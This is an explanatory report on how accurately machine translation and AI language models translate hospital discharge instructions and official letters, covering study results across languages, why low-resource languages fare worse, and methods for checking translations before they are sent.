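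There is no direct evidence that describing the reader in the prompt improves a hospital translation. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak (2026) got excellent results with a prompt refined over batches of 10 to 20 sheets, but did not compare it with a plain request to translate. The reviewers' only disagreement suggests that the reader's country could matter. One reviewer marked down "conmoción cerebral" as a translation of "concussion", for which Spanish also has "concusión". The wording was judged acceptable on a second look, and Carreras Tartak's team attributed the disagreement to regional vocabulary.

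### How the languages compare

Spanish does best in nearly every study. Carreras Tartak had two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified interpreters rate 100 randomly chosen sheets that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had translated. Average scores ranged from 4.8 to 5.0 on five-point scales for completeness, fluency, meaning, severity of errors and overall quality, and only the "concussion" sheet received a 3. The study did not compare Claude's translations with professional ones. HealthDay (2024) reported a study of 20 paediatric sheets in which machine translation performed about as well as professional translation in Spanish and Portuguese.

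Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. Both were less accurate in Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond translation*. At most 6% of the sheets contained a potentially harmful error.

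Kokorelias and her co-authors attribute the Russian result to the complexity of the doctors' sentences. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same English sentences were also translated into Spanish and Chinese. Russian is also a high-resource language, so an office cannot judge translation quality by how widely a language is used. The older software was no more consistent across languages. In Rao and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-3.5 made errors in 3.8% of sentences in Spanish, 24.2% in Vietnamese and 35.6% in Russian.

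The Seattle team compared its Microsoft system with professional translators on 34 real sheets, divided into 148 sections. Translators scored each section without knowing which version was which. In Spanish, they found an error that could affect care in 7% of sections for both the machine and the professionals. In Chinese, they found such errors in 52% of the machine's sections and 20% of the professionals', and in Vietnamese, 41% and 14%. Correcting the machine's draft by hand can close the gap in Chinese and Vietnamese. Brewster, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, found that corrected drafts did at least as well as professional translations in all six languages tested.

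Wu's team found little difference between tools. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The gap was larger in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google 3.19. The translators flagged five potentially harmful errors, none in ChatGPT-4's translations. The results justify choosing ChatGPT-4 for a trial in Albanian, but a study with four sheets and one translator per language is too small to show that it is safe.

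### What "non-inferior" means on a five-point scale

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) is the most direct comparison so far. The researchers randomly selected 53 staff-written discharge sheets, left the spelling and grammar errors in, and obtained 477 translations into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese from Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters. Other interpreters scored each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity of errors, without knowing its source.

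A machine counted as non-inferior if its average score was less than half a point below the professionals', after allowing for chance. Both machines met this standard for adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, but for fluency only in Chinese. The raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

The allowance for chance can decide whether a machine passes. In the Seattle study, Martos and colleagues set a stricter margin of 0.2. Their machine scored 0.08 below the professionals in Spanish on both adequacy and meaning. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data, reached 0.19 for adequacy and 0.20 for meaning. The machine therefore passed on adequacy and narrowly failed on meaning, although the average gap was the same. With a margin of 0.5, it would have passed on both.

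The wider margin does not explain why Chinese did well in 2026 and badly in Seattle, because Seattle's Chinese translations would have failed on all four scales even with a margin of half a point. The difference must come from the software, the sheets or the raters.

An average can also hide dangerous errors. Suppose the professionals score a perfect 5 for severity on all 53 sheets. The machine scores 5 on 50 sheets and 1 on the other three, each of which has an instruction to keep taking a medicine that the doctor has stopped. Its average is 4.77, which is 0.23 below the professionals'. By the standard formula, the confidence interval for the difference extends to about 0.48, so the machine counts as non-inferior even though about one patient in 18 goes home with dangerous advice.

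For this reason, a hospital should also count the sheets that contain at least one serious error. The 2026 researchers compared the proportions of clinically significant errors, meaning mistranslations that could change what a patient does and so cause harm, and found no significant difference between machines and professionals. In a small study, that is only weak evidence that the two are equally safe. In Seattle, 8 of the 34 Spanish sheets from the machine contained an error that could affect care, compared with 4 from the professionals, but the difference was not statistically significant. A manager reading such a study should ask for the counts and the wording of the worst errors.

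### Newer models

In these hospital studies, the newest language models that human raters judged were ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, both from 2024. Developers have since replaced them several times. *M-GATE* (2026), a general test of grammar and translation accuracy published in August, covers Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic had published by September. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested medical translation by four models from 2025 in eight languages, but used only automatic scores.

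Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, and it would be unreasonable to reject them because ChatGPT-3.5 was poor at Vietnamese. But before a hospital drops human review, it needs to know how often the current model makes serious errors in its patients' languages, which general rankings don't measure. The hospital could find out by repeating the Seattle study with its own sheets and translators, then reuse the same sheets to test the next model.

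### Whether patients understood

All of these ratings come from linguists and clinicians, who are familiar with discharge sheets. A patient may be frightened, in pain or unable to read well in any language, and may misunderstand even a sheet that received the highest ratings. The UCSF researcher Elaine Khoong, who worked on both the 2019 study and the one by Kong and colleagues, said in the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that no studies yet show that machine translation affects the quality of care.

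*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a London study by Stephen Hibbs and colleagues, tested how well readers understood a cancer information booklet in Bengali. An independent assessor failed the Google translation, with 51 marks out of 100, and passed the professional one, with 73. One sentence in the Google version told the patient to kill as many cancer cells as possible, when it should have said that the medicine would do this. Yet readers of the two versions understood the aim of treatment equally badly.

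In the second half of the study, 91 of the volunteers had a simulated consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Some received the usual English consent form, and others received a form with a professional Bengali translation set close to the English text. With the bilingual form, 27 of 45 people (60%) understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 16 of 46 (35%) with the English form. Hibbs and his co-authors suggest that people could read along and the interpreter could read out the translated terms instead of finding them on the spot. The volunteers were healthy and answered questions right after the consultation, so the study does not show what patients would do at home.

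That result is another reason to print both languages together when an interpreter goes through the sheet with a patient. Kokorelias and colleagues also recommend teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. A nurse might ask, through the interpreter, "What will you do with your kidney medicine tomorrow morning?" A wrong answer reveals a problem, whether the doctor mistyped, the software mistranslated or the patient misunderstood.

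## Why translation gets worse in some languages, and how it fails

Even if a hospital writes a clear sheet, protects the drug names and supplies a list of terms, the Tigrinya version will usually be worse than the Spanish one. Developers have far less text to train on in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software also breaks Tigrinya words into smaller pieces, and Tigrinya grammar differs from English more than Spanish grammar does. Offices in Helsinki or Berlin have a further difficulty because they often translate between two languages other than English.

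### Too little text, and much of it machine-made

Few developers disclose how much of each language they used in training, but the makers of Bloomz, an open language model, did. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reproduces some of their figures. English supplied 30.11% of the training text, Tamil 0.50% and Gujarati 0.07%, which is one page of Gujarati for about 430 pages of English. A phrase such as "on an empty stomach" probably appears thousands of times in the English text. If its Gujarati equivalent hardly appears, the model has little basis for choosing the right words. Dedicated translation systems learn from pairs of translated sentences, which are even scarcer. According to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), most studies of Tigrinya translation had fewer than 20,000 pairs, compared with millions for large languages.

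Collecting more web pages does not necessarily help. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) explains that genuine translations into small languages are so rare online that even a low error rate leaves a collection full of false matches. Suppose a program checks a billion pairs of sentences, of which 100,000 are real translations, and wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the false pairs. It accepts about a million false pairs, so more than 90% of its collection is wrong. If 100 million of the pairs were real, as might be the case for Spanish, less than 1% would be wrong.

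Machine translation has produced much of the text in smaller languages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) recorded how many languages each of 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages appeared in. Sentences in the ten languages with the least text appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Few website owners pay translators for eight languages at once, which suggests that much of this text was machine translated. Software that predicts translation quality without a reference translation gave sentences found in two languages an average score of 74.5, compared with 68.3 for those found in eight or more. Thompson's team measured quality only between large languages such as English, German and Chinese, so the poor quality of the text in small languages is an inference.

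The subject matter also narrows as sentences appear in more languages. Conversation and opinion, which included articles such as tips for new boat owners, rose from 22.5% of sentences found in two languages to 40.1% of those found in eight or more. Law and government fell from 7.2% to 4.8%, so a smaller share of the text is relevant to a benefits office. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made mass translation even easier.

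Machine-translated Wikipedia articles are a particular worry because developers commonly give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some uncorrected machine translation. Both estimates are rough. A 2026 position paper, *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that as models train on machine-translated text, rare words and grammatical forms become rarer with each round of training.

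### Words in pieces

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers fill the list mainly with words and pieces that appear often in their training text. A common English word therefore usually has its own token, but the model may have to build a Khmer or Tigrinya word from several pieces that mean little alone, and one wrong piece can make the whole word wrong.

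This matters most in languages that pack a lot into one word. Turkish "alın" means "take" and "almayın" means "do not take", so the three letters "may" make the instruction negative. *TIGQA* (2024) describes many cases in Tigrinya in which older systems translated a term from only part of the source word.

Qian and Scherrer devised the token activation rate, or TAR, to measure how well a model's list covers a language:

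TAR(l, M) = |T(l, M)| ÷ |V(M)|

Here V(M) is the full vocabulary of model M, and T(l, M) is the set of different tokens that appear when M splits up a sample of text in language l. The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The researchers ran 3,000 Arabic sentences through the tokenizer of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and found 2,469 different tokens. The model's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, so the rate for Arabic is 2,469 ÷ 151,669, or 1.63%. The rate is meaningful only when compared between languages, because no language comes near 100% when all of them share one vocabulary and the sample is small.

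The rate ranked languages in a fairly similar order to the published training shares of Bloomz and of EuroLLM, a European model, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each comparison covered only ten languages, and some were badly out of place. Gujarati has a higher rate in Bloomz than Tamil (2.30% against 1.73%), although Tamil had seven times as much training text. A low rate is therefore a warning sign, but a poor basis for ranking two similar languages.

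### Fifteen models, twenty-two language pairs

To see whether coverage is related to quality, the researchers had 15 models translate 3,000 sentences in each of 22 language pairs. English was the source in six pairs, the target in six and absent from ten. The table gives COMET scores, which predict how a human judge would rate a translation, for six of the models and four of the pairs.

| System | English to German | English to Tamil | Khmer to English | Arabic to Hebrew |
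|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ordinary mode | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.787 |
| NLLB, 54 billion parameters | 0.843 | 0.877 | 0.777 | 0.799 |
| Tower-Plus, 72 billion | 0.875 | 0.604 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.826 | 0.624 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.799 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.515 |

The best and worst of these six systems are 0.08 apart in German and 0.30 apart in Tamil. Tower-Plus, a language model specialised for translation, scores about the same as Google in German but comes last in Tamil. Its developers built it from a Qwen model, and Qwen2.5 also does badly in Tamil. NLLB, a dedicated translation system for 200 languages, is only fourth in German but first from Arabic to Hebrew. An office that chose its software based on German results could end up with the worst of the six systems for Tamil.

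Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low activation rates in nearly every model, and translation quality was lower in the pairs that included them. Across the 22 pairs, the correlation between TAR and COMET ranged from 0.32 for DeepSeek in its ordinary mode to 0.72 for Llama. DeepSeek is by far the largest of the open models, so a big model may make up for low coverage. The study shows only that low coverage and poor translation occur together, and both could result from a shortage of training text.

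Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they wrote more when the target language had a low activation rate. This seems to have helped Qwen3 4B, whose reasoning version scored 0.776 from English to Tamil, compared with 0.672 for the ordinary version. But DeepSeek scored lower from Arabic to Hebrew in its reasoning mode (0.668) than in its ordinary mode (0.787). An office therefore can't assume that turning on reasoning will improve translation for a language the model handles poorly.

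### Distance from English, and pairs without it

Some languages are hard to translate into from English even when there is plenty of training text. The Spanish for "Do not take these pills on an empty stomach" is "No tome estas pastillas con el estómago vacío", which follows the English order almost word for word. Tamil puts the verb last, so the software has to move "do not" from the start of the sentence to the end. Qian and Scherrer used URIEL, a database of language features, and found that translation scores tended to fall as the grammar of the two languages grew further apart. The correlation was between −0.18 and −0.59, depending on the model.

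Translation from Chinese to French scored lower than translation from French to Italian, although models have ample text in all three languages. The scores are not directly comparable, because the Chinese sentences came from TED talks and the French ones from Swiss government press releases.

The same problem affects their result for pairs without English. Google Translate averaged 0.786 on the ten pairs without English, 0.851 on those into English and 0.898 on those out of it, and the other systems showed a similar pattern. But six of the ten pairs were tested on TED talks, where Google averaged 0.738. On the other four, tested on Swiss press releases and a Korean–Chinese collection, it averaged 0.858, about the same as its average into English. Most TED talks are in English, so many of the Arabic and Hebrew sentences are probably separate translations of an English original and match each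 other only loosely. The gap may therefore be due more to the test material than to the absence of English.

There is still reason to expect some loss of quality when neither language is English. Fewer pages pair Finnish with Somali than pair either with English, and some software translates into English first and then into the target language. German distinguishes a formal "Sie" from a familiar "du", but English has only "you", so a polite German letter translated this way can arrive in French with the familiar "tu". An office translating between two such languages should have a translator compare the direct translation with one made from an English version of the letter.

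### What the errors look like

Omissions are among the hardest translation errors to notice. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* lists omission and mistranslation as frequent errors in that language. If a sheet says "Take one tablet in the morning and one at bedtime" and the translation ends after "morning", the patient takes half the daily dose and has no reason to think anything is missing.

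AI translation can also invent content. In September 2026, a BBC Welsh-language page on Facebook carried a story about two farmers, and the automatic English version said that they had completed an "ethnic harvesting challenge" and raised money to remember "two of the victims". An English reader would think there had been a disaster. Holderness (2026), in *Trust tech translation?*, passes on a reader's explanation that the farmers had sheared sheep for 24 hours for charity. The Welsh headline supports this, calling the event "eithriadol", which means "exceptional" and happens to share a few letters with "ethnic". On a larger scale, Wikipedia's editors restricted some paid contributors whose AI translations had added errors to articles, according to a 404 Media report quoted by Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*.

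Models can also add comments to a translation. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma 3, an open Google model, to translate a text, their detector found explanatory remarks in 99.7% of the outputs. When they told it to "only output the target text", the figure fell to 2.8%. An office that pastes translations straight into letters should include that instruction in its prompts.

Translation software can cause a dosing error even when it copies the figures exactly. "1.500 mg" means one and a half milligrams in English, but people in Vietnam and Brazil use the point to separate thousands, so a reader there could take it for fifteen hundred. Writing "1.5 mg" in the source removes most of the risk. Lost negatives are harder to prevent. In Turkish, "almayın" means "do not take", but without the letters "may" it becomes "alın", which means "take". Someone who doesn't know Turkish wouldn't notice that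 the letters were missing.

English terms left in a translation are sometimes an error and sometimes normal usage. Anyaegbuna and colleagues took 213 English medical terms from their documents and counted how many stayed in English in each machine translation. The share was 68.2% in Tagalog, 24.3% in Haitian Creole and 16.7% in Russian. Medical Tagalog uses English words such as "chemotherapy", so a high count there doesn't prove the translation failed. Across all languages, GPT-5.1 kept 34.6% of the terms in English and Kimi K2 kept 23.1%. A fair comparison would be the number that a professional translator keeps.

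A translation can get every fact right and still use the wrong register, meaning the wrong level of formality or kind of vocabulary. Korean verbs have endings that show respect for the person addressed, but the English "take this medicine" doesn't indicate which ending to use, so an elderly patient might get an instruction worded as if for a child. In Haitian Creole, the models took only 1.0% of a list of French medical terms from French, and Anyaegbuna's team concluded that the models favour medical vocabulary derived from English. A patient who learned the names of illnesses from French-speaking doctors in Haiti might not recognise that vocabulary.

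The software may also produce the wrong language. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) warns that models can confuse Tigrinya with Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used official language, because both use the Ge'ez script. An official who reads neither language could send the page without noticing. Even when Qian and Scherrer told the models to return only the translation, they detected the wrong language in 14.2% of the outputs of T5Gemma, a small Google model, and 0.4% of DeepSeek's. These figures are approximate because software that identifies languages also makes mistakes, especially with small languages.

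Translation software normally writes Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used in schools and newspapers, but most Arabic-speaking patients in American health care speak Moroccan, Levantine, Egyptian or Gulf Arabic. The standard variety is usually right for a printed letter, because professional translators use it too, but people with little schooling struggle to read it. The mismatch is worse for incoming messages, because people often write as they speak. Anyaegbuna's study did not test the spoken varieties separately.

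### Has the gap closed?

Anyaegbuna's team concludes that the best models now preserve medical meaning about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but people who have read translations into low-resource languages have found large gaps. This conflict matters to hospitals because the translators who must review their critical documents are hardest to find for these languages.

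Four leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, translated 22 public documents into eight languages. Half the documents were vaccine information sheets from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and half were leaflets from the American Cancer Society. On LaBSE, which scored the back-translations, the low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, averaged 0.952 and the four high-resource languages averaged 0.948. On COMET, which used professional translations as references, the low-resource languages averaged 0.837 and the high-resource languages 0.879. The LaBSE difference was small enough to be chance, but the COMET difference was not.

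The evidence from human raters starts in 2024, with the study of 20 children's discharge sheets by the Boston paediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, however, raters found potentially clinically significant errors in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals' (Gotkine, 2024, *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions*).

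The most recent human ratings come from a November 2026 study of Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model from 2025, translate medical questions and answers. They gave it ten sample translations and had it correct the spelling in a second pass. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals then rated 100 of the texts alongside a professional translator's versions, without knowing which was which. The translator's versions averaged 4.43 out of 5 and the machine's 4.02. The machine's versions scored lower on both medical accuracy (4.18 against 4.53) and fluency (3.86 against 4.33), and their scores varied more from text to text. This gap is much smaller than the Haitian Creole result might suggest, though average ratings and counts of dangerous errors measure different things.

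Newer models probably explain some of the difference between the Haitian Creole studies. ChatGPT-4 was already old when Anyaegbuna's team did its study, and the better systems in Qian and Scherrer's table show how much a strong model can improve Tamil translation. The Tetun result suggests that better software has not removed the gap everywhere, but it can't show whether the gap remains for Haitian Creole, because the language is different and the researchers did not use Google's strongest model.

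The documents may also have been unusually easy. The researchers chose texts that already had professional translations in all eight languages, so both the English and the translations could have been in the models' training data, unlike a newly written discharge note. To test for this, they shuffled the sentences and translated the documents again. Scores did not change significantly in 83% of the combinations of model and language, but Claude's Tagalog score dropped by 6.0%, a possible sign of memorisation. This is a weak test because shuffling leaves each sentence intact, so a model could still reproduce a memorised translation. The type of document also mattered, with cancer leaflets averaging 0.984 on LaBSE and vaccine sheets 0.919, a gap about 16 times as wide as the one between the language groups.

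LaBSE could hide a real difference, because back-translation can tidy up clumsy Haitian Creole that the patient still has to read. Anyaegbuna's team had a different model do the back-translation and the scores hardly changed, but the second model could have tidied up the text too. Similarity scores also tend to overrate machine translations. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, a similar tool, scored machine translations above human ones in all seven language pairs they tried. The scores are also a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) examined Arabic tweets in which people disclosed depression or thoughts of suicide, and found that common scores did not penalise mistranslations in proportion to their severity.

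The clearer gap in COMET scores is not decisive either, because the scores may not be comparable across languages. In Qian and Scherrer's test, Google Translate scored 0.902 into Tamil and 0.878 into German, though few people would conclude that its Tamil is better than its German. Part of the gap between 0.837 and 0.879 could come from how COMET scores Tagalog and Haitian Creole.

The four models also produced similar translations, which the team counts as evidence that the translations were correct. Agreement was high overall at 0.946, but slightly and significantly lower for the low-resource languages (0.937) than for the high-resource ones (0.945). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on the same machine-translated web pages could make the same mistakes.

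The choice of languages limits the conclusion most of all. Only Tagalog and Haitian Creole represented the low-resource group. Both use the Latin alphabet, and American agencies publish a good deal in each. Neither fairly represents Amharic, Tigrinya or Somali, in which Jue's translators in Seattle found invented words. The high-resource group includes Vietnamese, in which the machine did far worse than the professionals at the Seattle children's hospital, so an average over Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese sets a lower standard for comparison than Spanish alone would.

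Even among low-resource languages, the amount of text available only roughly predicts translation quality. In *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information* (2024), human reviewers found nine critical errors in Arabic and seven in Romanian that could put a patient's life at risk. They found none in Turkish, which the researchers also class as low-resource, and the Turkish translations had fewer errors of nearly every kind than the Spanish ones.

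The gap has probably narrowed for standard leaflets in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, but nobody has measured by how much with human readers. Anyaegbuna and colleagues say their data cannot support relaxing human review. To settle the question, a study could have bilingual clinicians rate Haitian Creole translations of new, staff-written discharge notes by current models and by professionals. The clinicians would count the dangerous errors without knowing which translations were which.

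### Looking up a language

An official first has to find out which language the person reads. "Arabic" or "Chinese" on a form is too vague, and the record may say "French" for a Haitian patient or "Ethiopian" for an Eritrean one. The exact name also matters when looking up data. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, give Malay only 24 points out of 100 for digital resources, while the closely related Indonesian ranks 11th in the world. Researchers have filed most of the shared material under Indonesian, so a low score can reflect labelling more than a shortage of text.

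The quickest way to estimate how well AI will translate a language is to check the language's share of a large text collection. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) sorts 60 languages by their share of one such collection, CulturaX, using cutoffs of 1% and 0.1%, almost the same as those of Anyaegbuna's team. Its low-resource group includes Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Nepali, Pashto, Tagalog, Tamil and Uzbek, and a school or clinic in a large city is likely to encounter several of these. The label "low-resource" isn't very informative on its own. Massoud and Ahmadi found that researchers had applied it or a similar term to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and others with more than a billion.

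Their index covers 8,168 languages and is more useful for the smaller ones. It counts how often each language appears in nine text collections, eleven models, nine standard tests, nine sets of translated sentences and the published grammars and dictionaries. Nearly three-quarters of languages score below 10, and only 2.4% score above 50. For officials assessing translation, the separate score for text collections is a better guide than the combined score. Across 807 languages, the text collection score had a rank correlation of 0.49 with how well three systems translated Bible verses, and the combined score had a weaker correlation. The index records whether a language is present in a collection, however poor the text is, so a good score shows only that decent translation is possible.

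The mark for tests shows whether anyone could have checked a supplier's claims. Only 210 languages appear in any of the nine tests. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Google Translate offers nearly 250, so some of its languages are almost certainly in none of the tests. There is even less test material on health. *OpenWHO* (2025), a collection of translated health texts for testing software, has 2,623 sentences in Arabic, 224 in Somali and 25 in Amharic. Twenty-five sentences are too few to reliably reveal an error that occurs once in a hundred sentences.

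An office can use these sources to sort most languages. If a language makes up more than 1% of web text and bilingual raters have tested the software on similar documents, as they have for Spanish discharge sheets, the office can rely on the published error rates. Vietnamese needs a local test despite its share of the web. So do Tagalog and Haitian Creole, for which the evidence is encouraging but comes from automatic scores and public leaflets. For Tigrinya, Somali and other languages with little web text and few tests, the office should assume that the software fails until its own translators have read a sample and found that it works.

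## Checking a translation before it goes out

Somebody has to find the errors in a machine translation before the reader acts on them. A qualified translator can do this by comparing the translation with the original. An official who does not read the target language has to use more software to find out what the translation means, and that software makes mistakes too.

### Reading it over

Reading a translation carefully does not help someone who doesn't know both languages. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with 452 visitors to a Washington museum, those with no Spanish did not notice any type of error. Faulty translations did not make visitors less confident in their answers either. Visitors misled by a translation were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but those without good Spanish still chose badly. These visitors were reading translations into a language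 they knew, whereas an official who sends a letter in Vietnamese without knowing the language cannot read the translation at all.

### One faulty phrase, five checks

Researchers have developed several aids for this situation. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) contains a good example to try them on. The English phrase, from travel advice issued during the pandemic, is "mandatory real-name registration for public transit cards". To create test material, the researchers had a language model plant an error in a correct Spanish translation, and it added "y la dirección" ("and the address"). The altered Spanish is fluent, and someone sleeping on a friend's sofa might conclude from it that they cannot get a bus pass.

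The back-translation is roughly "mandatory registration with real name and address for public transit cards", and the official has to notice the extra words, which is easy in one phrase but much harder on the ninth page of a tenancy agreement.

Quality estimation software scores a Spanish translation against the English original, without needing a correct translation for comparison. On xCOMET, Ki and colleagues' correct Spanish translations averaged 0.762, and those with an added phrase that changed the meaning averaged 0.708. When the planted error reversed the meaning, such as by replacing a word with its opposite, the average fell to 0.473. A score might therefore expose a reversed instruction, but an official who saw 0.71 for the bus pass would have little reason to worry. A passing mark that works for Spanish will not work for other languages, since correct Hindi translations averaged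 0.632, lower than the Spanish ones with the added phrase.

Similar software produces error highlights. It marks the doubtful words and may grade them as minor, major or critical. If it works, it highlights "y la dirección". The official then knows where the problem is but cannot read the highlighted words.

A language model can also write a one- or two-sentence explanation. The explanation might be correct, for example that the Spanish adds an address the English does not mention, or wrong, for example that the translation is accurate and natural. Both would be equally well written, so the official could not tell which to believe.

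A question-and-answer table takes the most computing. A language model lists the facts in the English, and a second program discards any that do not follow from it. A model then writes questions about the remaining facts, about three per sentence, and answers each of them twice, once from the English and once from a back-translation of the Spanish. For the bus pass, Ki and colleagues' system produced this:

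| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Is real-name registration mandatory for public transit cards? | Yes | Yes |
| What is mandatory for public transit cards? | Real-name registration | Registration with real name and address |

The first question misses the error and the second exposes it, so the check depends on which questions are asked. Software can turn the table into a score by rating how similar the two answers to each question are and averaging the ratings. If identical answers count as 1 and all others as 0, the bus pass example scores 0.5. The table is more useful than the score because the official can use its second row to ask a Spanish speaker a specific question.

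### Errors that back-translation hides

A back-translation involves two translations, and either can go wrong. The benchmark *M-GATE* has the same model translate each sentence out of English and back, so its results measure both steps together. Similarly, when an official translates a Spanish text back into English and the result reads strangely, the Spanish may still be fine. Translating the Spanish back with a second program helps, because an oddity that appears in both English versions is probably in the Spanish.

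The opposite failure, a back-translation that hides a real error, is more dangerous because the official sees nothing wrong. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery. One error weakened "must" to "should" in the Estonian version of "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." A small language model trained by Oksanen on the manufacturer's other manuals then translated the Estonian back as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." Anyone checking the English would approve the translation, and Estonian farmers would think collecting the oil was optional.

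The model had learned what such manuals normally contain, so its back-translations restored wording that the translations had lost. Before this training, 94% of the weakened obligations showed up in its back-translations, and afterwards only 30% did. Standard quality scores for its translations rose, so a supplier could honestly advertise the trained version as better. Most wrong numbers still showed up, 97% before training and 93% after. A benefits agency should be wary of any back-translation tool that a supplier has trained on the agency's own letters, since it may restore a missing "must" or "not" in the same way.

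Back-translation with general-purpose software hides fewer errors. Ki and colleagues planted serious errors in five languages, back-translated the text with Google Translate, and had GPT-4 check whether each error was still recognisable. Between 83% and 94% of the errors were, depending on the language and the type of error. The rate was lowest for omissions in Tagalog, about one in six of which disappeared in the back-translation. Errors that disappear this way don't show up in a question-and-answer table either, because its second set of answers comes from the back-translation.

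Oksanen's instruction to the model included the line "Do not correct, complete or improve the content", which is worth copying. It doesn't guarantee that errors will show, because the trained model had the same instruction and its output still masked errors. The official should also request the back-translation in a new conversation, because a chatbot can copy the English original from the old one.

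Another approach skips the back-translation. Oksanen trained the same small model to read the English and the translation side by side and report any differences. Training raised the share of planted errors it detected from 19% to 91%. But it missed every case where a tightening torque in "Nm" became "N", and it caught only 4% to 55% of the numbers that Oksanen had made ten times smaller. It also flagged 20 of 500 ordinary Finnish passages, and Oksanen found a real difference in only one. A much simpler program that compared only numbers and units caught every planted error of that kind, although it also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as "N·m" in place of "Nm". For a medicine sheet, those false alarms are worth accepting, since each takes a few seconds to check and a dose ten times too small can leave an infection untreated.

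### Whether the aids improve decisions

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four of these aids on people, leaving out the bare quality score. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed the answers of 72. The researchers chose 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, ten fit to share and ten not, based on ratings by five bilingual judges. Participants read each sentence and its translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. They then saw an aid, always of the same type for a given participant, and decided again.

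| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Good translations accepted, with aid | Bad translations caught, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Written explanation | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Question-and-answer table | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% |

The paper reports gains of 18.7% for back-translation, 16.1% for the table and 9.31% for explanations, relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the gains are about 11, 11 and 6. The gain from highlights could be due to chance. The results for the table and back-translation were too close to show which helped more, and the group given the table had scored somewhat higher before seeing it.

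People recognised good translations better than bad ones. Without an aid, they accepted 73% of the good translations and caught 51% of the bad ones, about as many as they would have by guessing. Even with the question-and-answer table, they would have shared nearly a third of the bad translations with the neighbour.

Written explanations were almost as good as the table at helping people spot bad translations. But they also led people to abandon correct decisions 48 times in 360, more often than any other aid. In 31 of those 48 cases, the person rejected a good translation. That wastes a translator's time but does not hurt the reader, so an office might reasonably prefer explanations to back-translation, even though back-translation did better in the study's headline figures.

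Half the translations in the test were bad, far more than an office should expect in Spanish. If 50 of 1,000 sentences were faulty and an official with the table did as well as these volunteers, the official would stop 34 faulty sentences and 144 good ones. Of the 822 that went out, 16 would be faulty, or about 2%, compared with 5% without checking. That is a real improvement for letters in which an error would be a nuisance. But officials who rarely see an error may become less alert than volunteers who knew they were taking a test.

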